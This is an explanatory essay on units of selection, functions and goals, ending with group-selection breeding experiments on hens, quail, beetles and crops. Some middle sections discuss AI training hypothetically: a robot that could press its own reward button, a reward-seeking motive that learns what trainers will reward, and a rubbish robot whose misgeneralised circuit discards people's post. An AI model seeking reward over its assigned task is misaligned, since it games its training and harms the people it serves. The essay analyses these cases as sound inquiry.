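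The main rival explanation of helping is *kin selection*, which is based on the genes relatives share. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Wilson quotes Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha, who judged in 2014 that most researchers on social evolution regard the two theories as equivalent. Lloyd disputes this in the June 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Lloyd argues that the usual demonstration shows only that both theories predict the same gene frequencies in simple models, and that kin-selection models tend to leave out the effects individuals' genes have on one another. Lloyd openly favours the researchers who study group selection experimentally, so the entry is partly a contribution to the dispute.

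Lloyd takes one result from that camp that bears on parasites like those in Holland's systems. Wade and Felix Breden calculated that a cheating mutant, which benefits from cooperation without helping, can spread through a population of helpers only if Hamilton's rule fails, whereas many biologists assume that cheaters always threaten to destroy cooperation. If the rule holds, helpers could have invaded a population of cheaters, and new cheaters remain at a low level that depends on how often mutation produces them and how strongly group selection removes them. This protection lasts only while the population keeps the same structure. In the worked example, regrouping the helpers was enough to reverse which behaviour spread, so an engineer who reorganises a system could allow parasites to spread again.

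### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd argues that "what is the unit of selection?" has stood for four questions:

- Which entity interacts with its environment as a whole, so that its success affects what gets copied?
- Which entity passes on its structure in copies?
- Which entity benefits in the long run?
- Which entity shows the adaptations that selection produces?

The last question is ambiguous because "adaptation" has two meanings. When soot darkened the trees in industrial England, dark peppered moths became more common. Dark moths already existed, so selection changed their numbers without producing a new trait. In Darwin's finches, selection over many generations produced beaks outside the range of the ancestral population. Some biologists call both results adaptations, but Williams reserved the word for improvements in design like the finches' beaks.

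These distinctions show that the main figures were answering different questions. Wynne-Edwards and Williams both asked about interaction and adaptation together. They counted a group as a unit of selection only if groups succeeded or failed as wholes and had also acquired adaptations of their own. Lewontin's 1970 paper was about interaction alone, so he could count the myxoma virus as a case of group selection without finding any group adaptations. The geneticist Sewall Wright complained in 1980 that Williams's followers had inferred "selection is almost entirely among genes" from "group adaptations are rare", which doesn't follow. Dawkins began with the question about benefit and used its answer to settle the others. He argued that only replicators survive in the long run, so adaptations must exist for their sake.

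Godfrey-Smith accepts most of these distinctions but doubts that the question about long-run benefit is scientific. We can find out which entities a trait helped to survive and multiply. Eyes, for example, help whole animals deal with the world, and selection has favoured eyes for that reason. Godfrey-Smith argues that once we know this, there is no further fact about who "ultimately" benefited. If that is right, some disagreements about whose interests a selection process serves are about a metaphor, and no experiment could settle them.

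### Genic pluralism and Lloyd's objection

Some philosophers thought the dispute was unnecessary. Kim Sterelny, Philip Kitcher and Ken Waters defended *genic pluralism*, the view that one selection process can have several equally good descriptions, and that one of them is always, or almost always, in terms of genes. In 1990 they urged their colleagues to stop "quibbling about the real unit of selection".

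Their standard example is sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, people with one ordinary allele (A) and one sickle-cell allele (S) do better than people with two of either kind. An *allele* is a version of a gene. Biologists usually say that selection here acts on pairs of alleles. Sterelny and Kitcher instead treat an allele's partner as part of its environment. If p is the share of A in the population, q is the share of S, and w is the success of each pair, then

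W(A) = p·w(AA) + q·w(AS)

W(S) = p·w(AS) + q·w(SS)

Suppose the success of the pairs AA, AS and SS is 0.9, 1 and 0.2. When S makes up 1% of the alleles, its success is 0.992 and that of A is 0.901, so S spreads. When S makes up 30%, its success is 0.76 and that of A is 0.93, so S declines. Their success is equal when S makes up one-ninth of the alleles. This calculation uses the success of individual alleles throughout, and a calculation using pairs predicts the same result.

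Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, objects that the three numbers on the right-hand side measure the success of people with each pair of alleles. To calculate W(A), one must first discover that pairs matter and then measure how people with each pair fare. The gene-level model therefore depends on the higher-level one and renames its parts.

A more complicated case makes the objection stronger. In house mice, males with one copy of the t-allele pass it to well over 80% of their sperm instead of the expected half, which favours the allele. Males with two copies are sterile, which works against it. Richard Lewontin and L. C. Dunn found that the allele was still rarer in the wild than these two effects predicted. Knowing that mice breed in small groups, they worked out that sometimes every male in a group is sterile and the group dies out. Waters showed how to describe all of this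 at the level of genes by listing the settings an allele can be in: what its partner is, whether it is in a male, and what kind of group it is in. Lloyd asks how Waters would know to include the group in the list if nobody had first investigated selection among groups.

Waters (2005) replies in *Why Genic and Multilevel Selection Theories Are Here to Stay* that the competing theories posit the same high-level and low-level causes but divide them up differently. Lloyd accepts that both kinds of model use information from several levels, but not that they treat causes differently, and again asks where the information comes from.

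The gene-level calculation can be correct even if Lloyd's objection holds. Similarly, an engineer can correctly calculate the average success of one routine over all the settings in which it runs. But if the engineer changes how routines are grouped or scored, that average will change, and the old value can't be used to predict the new one. That prediction requires knowing which entities interact, so pluralists still have to answer Lloyd's first question.

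### Evolution without replicators

Dawkins and Hull both tended to assume that natural selection always needs something that passes on its structure nearly intact, but Godfrey-Smith argues that it doesn't. Lewontin's heredity condition requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the population. Suppose every animal's height is the average of its parents' heights. No animal is a copy of either parent, but if tall animals leave more offspring, the average height rises.

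Godfrey-Smith keeps the idea of a replicator for the narrower purpose of explaining how differences pass from one generation to the next. He defines Y as a *replicate* of X if the two are similar in some relevant respect and X helped to produce Y in a way that accounts for the similarity. A photocopy is a replicate of the original page, even though the machine does most of the copying. Thumbs recur in every generation, but a child's thumb is not a replicate of a parent's thumb, because the parent's thumb did not cause the similarity.

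The definition becomes hard to apply when many causes contribute to the resemblance. Godfrey-Smith still considers a bird's song a good candidate for a replicator, although it passes from sound to a pattern in a young bird's brain and back to sound. But much of human culture blends so many sources that there is no single original, and the same would be true of a neural network that learned from the outputs of a hundred older networks. Selection could still act on such networks if they resembled the ones they learned from, even though nobody could say which was a copy of which. Godfrey-Smith adds that life on Earth relies heavily on replicators, and that organisms may be unable to reliably inherit an open-ended range of variations without them.

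Reproduction also comes in degrees. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, considers a strawberry plant that sends out a runner that grows into a new plant. Some botanists call this growth of the old plant, but under either name the new plants can evolve by natural selection if they vary, differ in how many runners they produce and pass on their traits. A retrovirus such as HIV determines the form of its offspring through its genetic sequence, while the infected cell supplies all the material. Godfrey-Smith calls this *formal reproduction*. A prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold, is a more doubtful case of reproduction because it reshapes proteins that already exist.

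A *Darwinian population*, in Godfrey-Smith's terms, is any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. No sharp boundary separates the clear cases from the marginal ones. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2015) develops Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that competition over reproduction is a core feature of the clear cases. If so, Lewontin's bacteria, which don't compete for food, would be an imperfect example.

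Unlike Lloyd, Godfrey-Smith holds that the phrase "unit of selection" is unambiguous, and that the units at any level are the members of the Darwinian population at that level. On his view, units must therefore be things that reproduce, whereas Lloyd's interactors need not be.

### One learning system, four answers

In an imaginary example of this difference, an engineer runs a large population of neural networks that control delivery robots in a simulated warehouse. Each network has its own weights and its own training recipe (the learning algorithm and settings such as the step size), which nobody edits. In each round, the networks first train, which changes their weights. The engineer then pairs them at random, scores each pair as a team, and overwrites the members of low-scoring teams with weights and recipes from the members of high-scoring ones.

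At the start, half the networks are workers, which deliver parcels, and half are idlers, which don't. In the first round, each member of a team leaves two copies if both members are workers, one if only one is, and none if neither is.

| Question | Answer | A change that would alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which entity interacts? | The team | The engineer scores each network separately |
| Which entity passes on its structure in copies? | The weights, together with the recipe | The engineer copies only recipes and trains new networks from scratch |
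| Which entity shows adaptations? | The network | The engineer keeps successful teams together |
| Which entity benefits in the long run? | The recipe | The engineer stops training, so that weights last too |

The team is the interactor because members of the same team always leave the same number of copies, whatever each of them did. An idler paired with a worker does as well as the worker. Workers still spread because they leave 1.5 copies on average and idlers leave 0.5, which raises the workers' share from 50% to 75%. Calculating those averages requires knowing that the engineer scores teams, though a pluralist could still attribute them to the weights alone.

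The workers' rise to 75% resembles the spread of dark moths, because no new ability has appeared. Suppose that after hundreds of rounds most networks contain a circuit that slows a robot down when another is near. That circuit would look more like a finch's beak, and the adaptation would belong to the network, because the whole circuit is inside it. Before attributing the circuit to selection among teams, the engineer would have to rule out ordinary training as its source, for example by training a second population in the same way but copying its networks at random. A division of labour between two particular networks would be an adaptation of the team, but random pairing breaks up these partnerships after every round, much as a common pool of migrants breaks up groups of animals.

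Training rewrites the weights in every round, but the recipes carry over unchanged. If one recipe keeps producing networks that do well in teams, it will still be there after a hundred rounds, and by Dawkins's standard of long-run survival it is the beneficiary. Godfrey-Smith would say that calling it the beneficiary adds nothing to the fact that it survived.

Lloyd and Godfrey-Smith would also describe the teams differently. A winning team has no offspring, because its members' copies go into new random pairs. The networks therefore form a Darwinian population and the teams don't, even though selection depends on the team's score. The networks' own reproduction is formal, like a retrovirus's, and also somewhat like a prion's, because the engineer changes the numbers in an existing network.

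The question of what selection favors therefore has no single answer here. A high team score decides success, the circuit is for avoiding collisions, and the recipes that last are those whose networks do well with random partners after a short period of training. These answers support different predictions. If the engineer later gives each robot a warehouse to itself, slowing down near other robots will no longer affect any score, but the circuit will remain in the weights until further training or copying removes it.

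## Philosophical arguments on whether selection gives a thing goals

The circuit that slows warehouse robots down stays in their weights because of its past effects. Many philosophers of biology think such a history is enough to give a thing a function, but whether it also gives the thing a goal is much less clear.

### Functions from a history of selection

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. The heart's function is to circulate blood, because without circulation the body would die and the heart with it. Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with the case of a hose leaking gas in a laboratory. The gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal the leak. What the leak does therefore explains why it is there, but nobody thinks its function is to knock out scientists.

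Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan each concluded that Wright had left out selection. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The leak has no function because it was never selected over other leaks for poisoning people. This *selected-effects theory*, the standard form of the etiological account, also explains how things can malfunction. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping because past hearts were selected for pumping.

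Other philosophers tried to repair Wright's proposal without mentioning selection. Some required anything with a function to belong to a system that maintains itself in several ways, or through parts that do different things. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that panic disorder would count as such a system. Someone who has had one attack watches for odd bodily sensations, which makes another attack more likely, and avoids the situations that would have shown the fear to be mistaken. The disorder maintains itself through several parts that do different things, but doctors don't regard causing the next attack as the function of any of them.

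A software fault that blocks its own error reports is like the leak. It persists because it blocks those reports, but hiding is not its function unless it outcompeted rival faults by hiding.

Philosophers also disagree about how much selection a function requires. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes strong and weak versions of the etiological theory. To have a function on the strong version, a trait must have been selected over alternatives, while on the weak version it need only have helped its bearers' ancestors to survive and reproduce. When every component has the trait to the same degree, the selection term in the Price equation is zero, so during that period only the weak version can give the trait a function.

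### Keeping instead of copying

Neander and Millikan had in mind things that leave copies, but training a single neural network copies nothing. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that the restriction to copying is arbitrary. In this theory, a trait's function is the activity that helped it multiply *or last* better than alternatives in the same population. Garson argues that people accept the selected-effects theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction, and that a history of outlasting rivals does the same.

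Garson's main example is connections between neurons. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, after a few months most neurons in its visual cortex respond only to the open eye. If they cover both eyes, the neurons still respond to both. Disuse alone can't explain the difference, so the researchers inferred that connections from the open eye displace the others. The surviving connections made no copies of themselves, but Garson holds that they have acquired the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain.

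This argument depends on competition. Under Hebb's rule, a connection strengthens whenever one neuron frequently activates another. Garson thinks this strengthening alone creates no new function, because the connection does not have to outcompete any others.

Critics objected that the generalised theory would also give functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away before hard ones, so hardness explains which rocks remain. But hardness in a rock isn't *for* anything, and a rock that erodes hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first replied that scattered rocks don't form a population, because how long one lasts doesn't affect the others. Neander then suggested a pile, in which hard rocks grind down soft ones. Garson answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours. Nerve endings competing for a single muscle fibre all affect one another, but in a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of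 the 45 possible pairs touch. Brandon Conley and Peter Schulte defeated this reply with a rock tumbler and a rockfall, in which any rock can strike any other.

In 2024 Garson conceded the point and revised the definition. The members of a population must now be of the same type and affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. Two mice running for the same food pellet qualify, but rocks in a tumbler don't, because they damage one another without using anything up.

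Under Garson's revised definition, a trait can spread without having a function. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, so neither strain affects the other's access to food. Faster division spreads through the test tube, but it has no function there under the revised definition.

Some kinds of learning clearly involve a shared resource. In Cross learning, the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so one action's probability can rise only if others fall. Gradient descent is harder to classify. Suppose two circuits in a network add their outputs, a and b, to predict the number 1, and the error is (1 − a − b)²/2. Gradient descent then pushes each output upwards with a strength of 1 − a − b. When both outputs are zero, the push on each is 1. If the first circuit reaches 0.9 while the second is still near zero, the push on the second falls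 to about 0.1. The circuits share the uncorrected error, and one that learns early can leave the other undeveloped. If uncorrected error counts as a resource, the circuit that learned first has a function in Garson's sense. A circuit that grew without affecting any other would be more like a connection strengthened by Hebb's rule. Only studies of trained networks can show how common each case is.

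### Butlin's distinction between functions and goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, agrees that learning can give the parts of a system functions, but argues that only some kinds of learning give the whole system a goal. Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a bird's pecking at red pellets counts as an action if an internal state that tracks red pellets causes the pecking, and the bird learned to peck in that state partly because the state tracks them.

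Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, would then be an agent. During training, AlexNet labeled each image, and gradient descent adjusted its weights based on how that label compared with the correct one. Patterns of activity in the network came to produce the label "panda" because they track pandas. AlexNet therefore has the function of classifying images, but Butlin does not think it pursues a goal, any more than a heart does.

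According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to how its outputs change its later inputs. It was trained by *supervised learning*, which supplies the right answer for each input, and its own answers had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the learner faces next, and the learner comes to favour actions that make later rewards possible. Butlin says that such learning is sensitive to *instrumental value*.

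Q-learning shows how this works. Suppose a robot at a door can deliver a nearby parcel for a reward of 1, which ends the run. Or it can fetch a key for no reward and then open a room for a reward of 10. After each action, the robot adjusts its estimate Q of how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s:

change in Q(s, a) = α·(R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α is a step size. Let γ be 0.9, α be 0.5 and every estimate start at zero. The first time the robot fetches the key, the estimate for fetching it doesn't change, because the estimate for opening the room is still zero. The robot then opens the room, and the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time the robot fetches the key, the estimate for fetching it rises to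 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The estimate for the nearby parcel can never exceed 1, so the robot comes to prefer the key.

The key's contribution to later reward now explains why the robot fetches it. Butlin thinks this sort of explanation attributes a goal to the whole robot, because the whole robot carries out the sequence of actions. The same test applies to other systems.

| System | Does it have a goal? | Butlin's reason |
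|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its outputs don't affect its later inputs |
| DQN, which learned Atari games by Q-learning | Yes | It learned to choose moves for the later points they make possible |
| A bandit learner, which finds the best-paying of several options | Generally no | The options stay the same whatever it chooses |
| A planner with a model of its environment supplied by a programmer | No | It looks ahead but has learned nothing |
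| A network trained by supervised learning to imitate DQN | No | Its own training ignored the later effects of its moves |
| A language model trained only to predict text | No | Its outputs in training didn't affect its inputs |

Like bandit learners, the Cross learner with two fixed rewards undergoes selection in the broad sense but has no goal on Butlin's account.

The imitator of DQN could make exactly the same moves as DQN in every situation, old or new, and Butlin would still say that only DQN has a goal, because only DQN has the right history. A goal in this sense explains how a system came to behave as it does, but it doesn't improve predictions for anyone who already knows what the system will do in each situation. Butlin accepts this drawback, and also holds that DQN remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights so that it can no longer learn.

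Butlin reaches a clear conclusion only about language models trained to predict text. The paper mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI improved by reinforcement learning from people's ratings, but doesn't say whether that training gave it a goal. The answer seems to depend on what counts as an output. If each word is an output, the training does give the model a goal, because each word becomes part of the input for the next and the reward covers the whole response. If the whole response is a single output, as Butlin says of sentences from a translation program, the training looks more like a bandit problem, since a response has no effect on the next prompt. Models clearly have goals in Butlin's sense if they are trained by reinforcement on long tasks, in which they write code, run it and read the error messages before trying again.

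Butlin's later work keeps the emphasis on instrumental value. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin starts from the worry that language agents choose outputs by sampling from a statistical model of human language, which looks nothing like pursuing a goal. The later criterion is whether a system uses information about its goals to change itself in ways that improve its chances of reaching them over several steps, and one lucky change doesn't count. Butlin has also argued that learners that use a model of the environment to search ahead can act for reasons, which is more than the minimal agency of DQN. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a similar requirement for agency of any kind, that an agent must be able to model what would follow from different actions. DQN would probably fail that test, because it learns how valuable its moves are without learning what they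 lead to.

Butlin's account also leaves it unclear whether selection among whole recommenders could give them goals if they learned nothing themselves. A recommender trained only on the current click is like AlexNet, but an outer loop that compares recommenders after a month responds to how their stories change the audience. Butlin counts *Monte Carlo control*, a method that averages the total reward that followed each action, as sensitive enough to instrumental value, even though it keeps no record of what each action led to. Comparing monthly scores uses much the same kind of information. But Butlin's definition also requires learning, and Butlin leaves its application to evolved organisms for later work.

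### Whether all the traits serve one purpose

Even if whole systems can have goals, selection may have favoured parts that work towards different outcomes. On Garson's theory, even a single trait can have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to pursue things like food and sex, and it may learn to pursue cocaine at their expense. In an example from David Sloan Wilson, selection among individuals may favour sexual aggression in water striders, while selection among groups may disfavour it. Garson finds such conflicts interesting and doesn't think they are a problem for functions, but they make it harder to attribute goals. If half of a thing's traits work towards an outcome and half work against it, describing it as an agent that seeks that outcome poorly predicts what it will do.

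Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that we may treat an evolved entity as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. Most organisms come close, because their genes usually have the same chance of reaching the next generation, so the same things help them all spread. A male mouse with the t-allele falls short, because the allele spreads through his sperm even though it can leave his sons sterile.

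In *Capturing the Superorganism* (2009), Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen asked when selection would lead a group to behave as if it were trying to maximise its own success. They concluded that selection within the group must be absent, not just weaker than selection between groups, either because the members are genetically identical or because something completely prevents them from competing to reproduce. They also concluded that policing, in which members punish or suppress cheats, can't itself be a group adaptation. Okasha and Cédric Paternotte later argued that the conditions for group adaptation depend on how one interprets the mathematical link between selection and optimisation.

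The conditions are demanding, and neither group in the worked example meets them, because the share of helpers falls within each group even when helping spreads overall. If the engineer gives every member its group's mean success, members no longer compete within their group.

A lack of internal competition only makes a shared purpose possible. Warehouse teams have no internal competition, but their members are randomly re-paired after every round, so there is little reason to call a pair an agent.

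A network trained to reduce a single error is a better candidate for having goals. Gradient descent adjusts every weight to lower the same error, so no part is rewarded for raising it for the rest. We should expect such a network to be more unified than Holland's separately rewarded rules. This expectation is weaker for a model trained first to predict text and then on several kinds of reward, because habits from one stage may work against what the next stage rewarded.

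### Aims that coincide during selection

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that the theory of natural selection can't explain what a trait was selected for. In a pond where every small dark moving speck is a fly, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at specks eat equally well, so both descriptions of the trait correlate equally with success. A human breeder could intend to select for one of them, but evolution has no intentions, and they saw nothing else in the theory that would favour either description.

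The usual reply is Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. Sober illustrates it with a toy in which balls fall through holes of different sizes. Balls of the same size share a colour, and the smallest, which reach the bottom, are green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because only size affects whether a ball gets through. Fodor answered that we know this only because we know how the toy works, and that the theory of natural selection describes no mechanism of that kind. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied that biology doesn't need a general mechanism. In each particular case, some traits cause success and others merely accompany it, and biologists can often find out which by experiment.

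Block and Kitcher are right about function, since selection can have causes even if we can't derive them from a general theory. But a version of Fodor's worry still applies to goals. The frog's snapping is for catching flies, because flies nourished its ancestors. If its visual system responds to any small dark speck, though, the frog will also snap at a pellet that a researcher flicks past it. Knowing the function isn't enough to predict what the frog will aim at when a speck isn't a fly.

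The same problem can arise in training. Suppose a robot is rewarded for the weight of rubbish in its bin, and all the rubbish on the training floor happens to be white. Putting rubbish in the bin earned the reward, but a circuit that grabs white objects would have earned just as much as one that recognises rubbish. In an office, a robot with the white-object circuit might throw away someone's post. An engineer can't tell from the history of rewards which circuit the robot has.

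### Hidden agendas

Biologists have long written about genes as if they wanted things. Richard Francis called one result *Darwinian paranoia*, the tendency to see a reason or a strategy behind every product of evolution. Godfrey-Smith takes up the phrase in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* and describes two kinds of story that people find too easy to believe. In one, a large and kindly agent arranges everything for the best. In the other, small hidden agents pursue their own agendas at our expense. He puts both selfish genes and possession by demons in this second category. Boudry raises a related doubt about AI systems, arguing that they have no stake in whether they are copied.

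Daniel Dennett has long defended describing the parts of a mind as small agents, as long as each is simpler than the whole it helps to explain. Okasha's condition offers another defence, since it allows talk of agents when traits serve a single purpose and not otherwise. Neither defence shows that a given component is an agent. Saying that the software team's idle routine "wants credit" adds only the prediction that it would look for a way into a new kind of log, and that prediction is false. Francis and Godfrey-Smith are right to object to agential language when it adds only false predictions.

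### Whether reward becomes the aim

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. Turner points out that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led up to the reward. Nothing in this process requires the network to represent the reward, let alone seek it, though many people had assumed that a system trained on reward would want it.

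Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the patterns that were active at the time, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does and could press it. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but the robot has no existing motive to bring that about, because nothing in its past rewarded thoughts about buttons.

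This is compatible with Butlin's account, which explains such a robot's actions by their contribution to reward, because the two address different things. Butlin says explicitly that the account doesn't describe having a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit. A robot could therefore have reward as its goal in Butlin's historical sense even if everything it represents and plans for concerns rubbish.

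One answer to Turner is that some learners compute with reward directly. R-Max, an algorithm that Butlin discusses, keeps a table of the reward it expects in each situation and another of where each action leads. It calculates several steps ahead and chooses the sequence of actions with the highest total expected reward. R-Max therefore maximises predicted reward, so Turner's conclusion can't hold for every design. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes learners with a model of the world in a way closer to Turner's view, comparing them to an agent with desires, paired with a little demon that manipulates those desires. The agent acts on its current desires, and reward changes what they are.

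Another answer is that a reward-seeking motive could do well in training even if Turner is right about how reward works. If a network comes to represent how its trainers assign reward, a habit of working out what they will reward could succeed across many tasks where narrower habits fail. Training would then strengthen that habit for the same reason it strengthens any other. Mallen and Shlegeris list this motive among those that fit a model's behaviour in training. Turner's argument shows that training on reward doesn't guarantee such a motive, but not that the motive is unlikely. Its likelihood depends on which variations arise in training and how much reward each one receives.

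### The claim that survives

The claim that a trait spreads doesn't depend on any of these disputes. We can also still say that a component has a function if its own effects caused it to outdo its rivals and, on Garson's revised account, if those rivals used a common resource. But we can't infer in general that a selected component has a goal. Selection does sometimes produce things that pursue goals, including animals, and reinforcement learning can give a whole system a goal in Butlin's sense, but neither fact shows that a component that exists because it achieved X will adjust its behaviour to achieve X. A frog's snapping, for example, was selected for catching flies, but the frog also snaps at pellets.

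## Experiments on animals, genes and microbes

Breeders can choose which entity to score and then count what has spread. Several have kept the desired outcome the same and changed only whether they credited an individual or its group.

### Whole cages of hens

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began breeding for hens that could live together with their beaks intact. Each cage held a family of hens with the same father, and he kept or rejected the whole family based on how the cage did as a group (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

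Between the second generation and the sixth, yearly mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of that gain in eggs came from hens living longer, because average survival over the year doubled from 169 days to 348, while the daily rate of laying rose by about a third. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

Muir also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where no hen could peck another, and 9.1% of those hens died in the sixth generation. The selected hens therefore survived in groups about as well as unselected hens did alone. But single cages don't show how unselected hens would have fared in groups, so better care over the years could explain part of the fall in mortality. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, a companion paper on behaviour, used a better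 design, keeping the selected line, the unselected line and a commercial strain at the same time in both single cages and cages of twelve.

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, report that in the earlier hen work, selecting the best individual layers had the opposite effect. Hens selected this way laid fewer eggs over the year, pulled out one another's feathers and died more often from cannibalism. They write that both kinds of selection started from the same stock. Craig and Muir's comparison, however, used a commercial strain, which may have differed from the selected line in many ways besides the unit of selection. The hen experiments are therefore good evidence that selecting cages works, but weaker evidence of how much worse selecting individuals would have been.

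### Why the heaviest quail made the others lighter

Muir and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with quail, breeding two lines from one stock for weight at 43 days. Each cage held sixteen birds, and a bird that died early counted as weighing nothing. In one line the cage-mates were half-siblings, and in the other no two had the same father. In both lines, the researchers used the same statistical method to estimate each bird's genetic merit from its own weight and its relatives' weights, then bred the birds with the highest estimates. Aggressive birds reduce their cage-mates' weights, which lowers their own family's estimates when they live with relatives and other families' estimates when they don't.

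Birds caged with relatives gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, while birds caged with non-relatives gained 0.13 grams, which is not significantly different from zero. In the later rounds, 6.6% of the birds caged with relatives died, compared with 8.5% of those caged with non-relatives.

An earlier experiment on the same population selected birds only for their genes' effect on their own weight. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a paper on rabbits that reviews this work, reports that the quail got no heavier and that deaths rose. A line selected for the combined effects of a bird's genes on itself and its cage-mates gained 0.52 grams per round.

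The published estimates show why selecting for a bird's own weight did so badly. In Muir and colleagues' model, a bird's weight is the sum of a direct effect of its own genes, an indirect effect from the genes of each of its fifteen cage-mates, and a remainder. The direct effects have a variance of 24.6, and their covariance with the indirect effects is −1.2. A bird whose genes add 1 gram to its own weight reduces each cage-mate's weight by an average of 1.2/24.6, or about 0.05 grams. The fifteen cage-mates together lose 0.73 grams, leaving a net gain of only 0.27 grams. If the covariance had been below −1.64, selecting for heavier birds would have reduced their average weight.

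Scoring groups gives the breeder access to differences that a bird's own weight hides. A bird's total contribution to the cage is its direct effect plus fifteen times its indirect effect. The indirect effects have a variance of 1.04, so the total contribution has a variance of

24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6

The variance in weight among birds in unrelated groups is smaller, at about 165. On these estimates, quail differ more in how their genes affect their cage-mates than in how those genes affect their own weight. Muir and colleagues give the same explanation for the hens, whose early response to group selection was larger than the superiority of the chosen parents.

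The breeder wanted productive cages throughout, but the traits that spread depended on whose performance was used to select birds for breeding, as the argument about implicit incentives predicts. The results don't show that any hen or quail cares about the cage. A bird that pecks less because it is placid or slow to notice its neighbours raises the cage's score as much as one that is trying to help the cage, and nobody tested for the difference.

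### Beetles, cress and cereals

Flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species, which feeds the cannibal but shrinks its population. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, used this conflict to set selection among populations against selection within them. Every 37 days, Wade counted the adults in each population and founded the next set from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. In a control series, where selection could act only within populations, average population size fell from over 200 adults to near 50 in nine rounds.

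After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Group selection for large size prevented most of a decline that selection within populations would otherwise have caused, but it didn't make populations larger than the original ones. Looked at alone, the average of 178 might therefore have suggested that group selection had very little effect.

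Mayo and Gilinsky (1987), in *Models of Group Selection*, distinguish a group whose members leave many offspring from a group that founds many new groups. They argue that only success in founding new groups can make group selection a causal process separate from selection among individuals. Wade's populations meet that part of their test because whole populations founded new ones.

Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists twelve laboratory studies of group selection, all of which found a significant response. One of them, on thale cress, varied selection both among populations and among the plants within them. Goodnight grew sixteen plants to a population and chose the three populations with the largest average leaf area, the three with the smallest, or three at random. Within the chosen populations, Goodnight bred from the eight plants with the largest leaves, the eight with the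 smallest, or eight at random. The experiment tested every combination. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that leaf area responded to the choice of populations but not to the choice of plants. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) instead reports that selecting plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller ones.

Goodnight also selected whole communities of two beetle species, for either population size or the rate at which beetles emigrated, and then separated the species. Neither species showed any effect of the selection on its own. When Goodnight paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the difference in emigration reappeared, but the difference in population size didn't. Population size had therefore come to depend on the genes of both species together. In Lloyd's terms, the adaptation seems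 to belong to the community, because neither species carried it alone.

A recent trial on cereals supports the same conclusion but has weaker controls. Vain, Semchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, sowed plots of oat and barley densely and took all the seed for the next round from the plot with the most protein. After eight generations both crops yielded more than in their first season in the field, though only barley improved relative to commercial varieties in neighbouring plots. Both also grew less root, which fits the idea that plants in a crowded field waste resources competing for water and nutrients. But the trial had only one selected line per crop and no comparison lines that were unselected or selected plant by plant, so chance or the vigour of the original cross could have contributed.

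### Whether this is only kin selection

Muir's caged hens were at least half-sisters, so an obvious objection is that relatedness explains the result. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene that makes a hen spare her cage-mates can spread because many of them carry it too. The same explanation could also apply to Wade's beetles. Wade assembled the first groups at random, but each successful population founded its own successors, so its members became relatives over successive rounds.

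As a redescription, this objection is mostly sound, and the quail results support it, since caging relatives together gave ten times the response. Goodnight replies that the r in Hamilton's rule measures how much of the variation lies between groups, and that shared ancestry is only one way to put it there. The two-species communities are the hardest case for the objection, because the response depended on how the two species' genes worked together even though the species have no recent common ancestor.

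The argument about implicit incentives does not depend on whether kin selectionists or group selectionists are right. Both expect peaceful hens when the breeder scores families in shared cages, and aggressive hens when the breeder scores hens individually among strangers. They disagree about how to divide up the causes.

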